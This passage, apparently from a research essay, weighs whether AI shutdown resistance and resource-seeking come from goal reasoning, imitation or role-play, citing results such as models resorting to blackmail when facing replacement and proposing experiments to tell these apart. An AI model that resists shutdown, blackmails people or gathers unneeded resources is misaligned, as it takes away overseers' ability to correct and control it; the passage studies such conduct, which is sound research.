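Boudry claims that a model's goals are narrow and depend on context. Researchers could test this by giving a model unrelated jobs and checking whether it protects the same unassigned aim across them, even when this makes it worse at the jobs. Such behavior would be evidence against the claim. None of the experiments described here included this test.

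If models resist shutdown because they reason that staying on will help them achieve their goals, they should resist less when staying on cannot help. DeepMind found no resistance once the work was finished, which supports this explanation. But Anthropic's models often resorted to blackmail even when their successor shared their goals, which counts against it.

If a capable model still gathered unnecessary resources after training on text with no accounts of ambitious people or self-preserving machines, imitation would be a poor explanation. Nobody has yet run that experiment on a model able to carry out long tasks. Role-play would be hard to defend as an explanation if a model had clear evidence that its actions affected real people, acknowledged this in its reasoning, and carried on. The transcripts from AISI might contain such a case, but AISI's analysis so far has found mixed evidence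 about what the agents believed.
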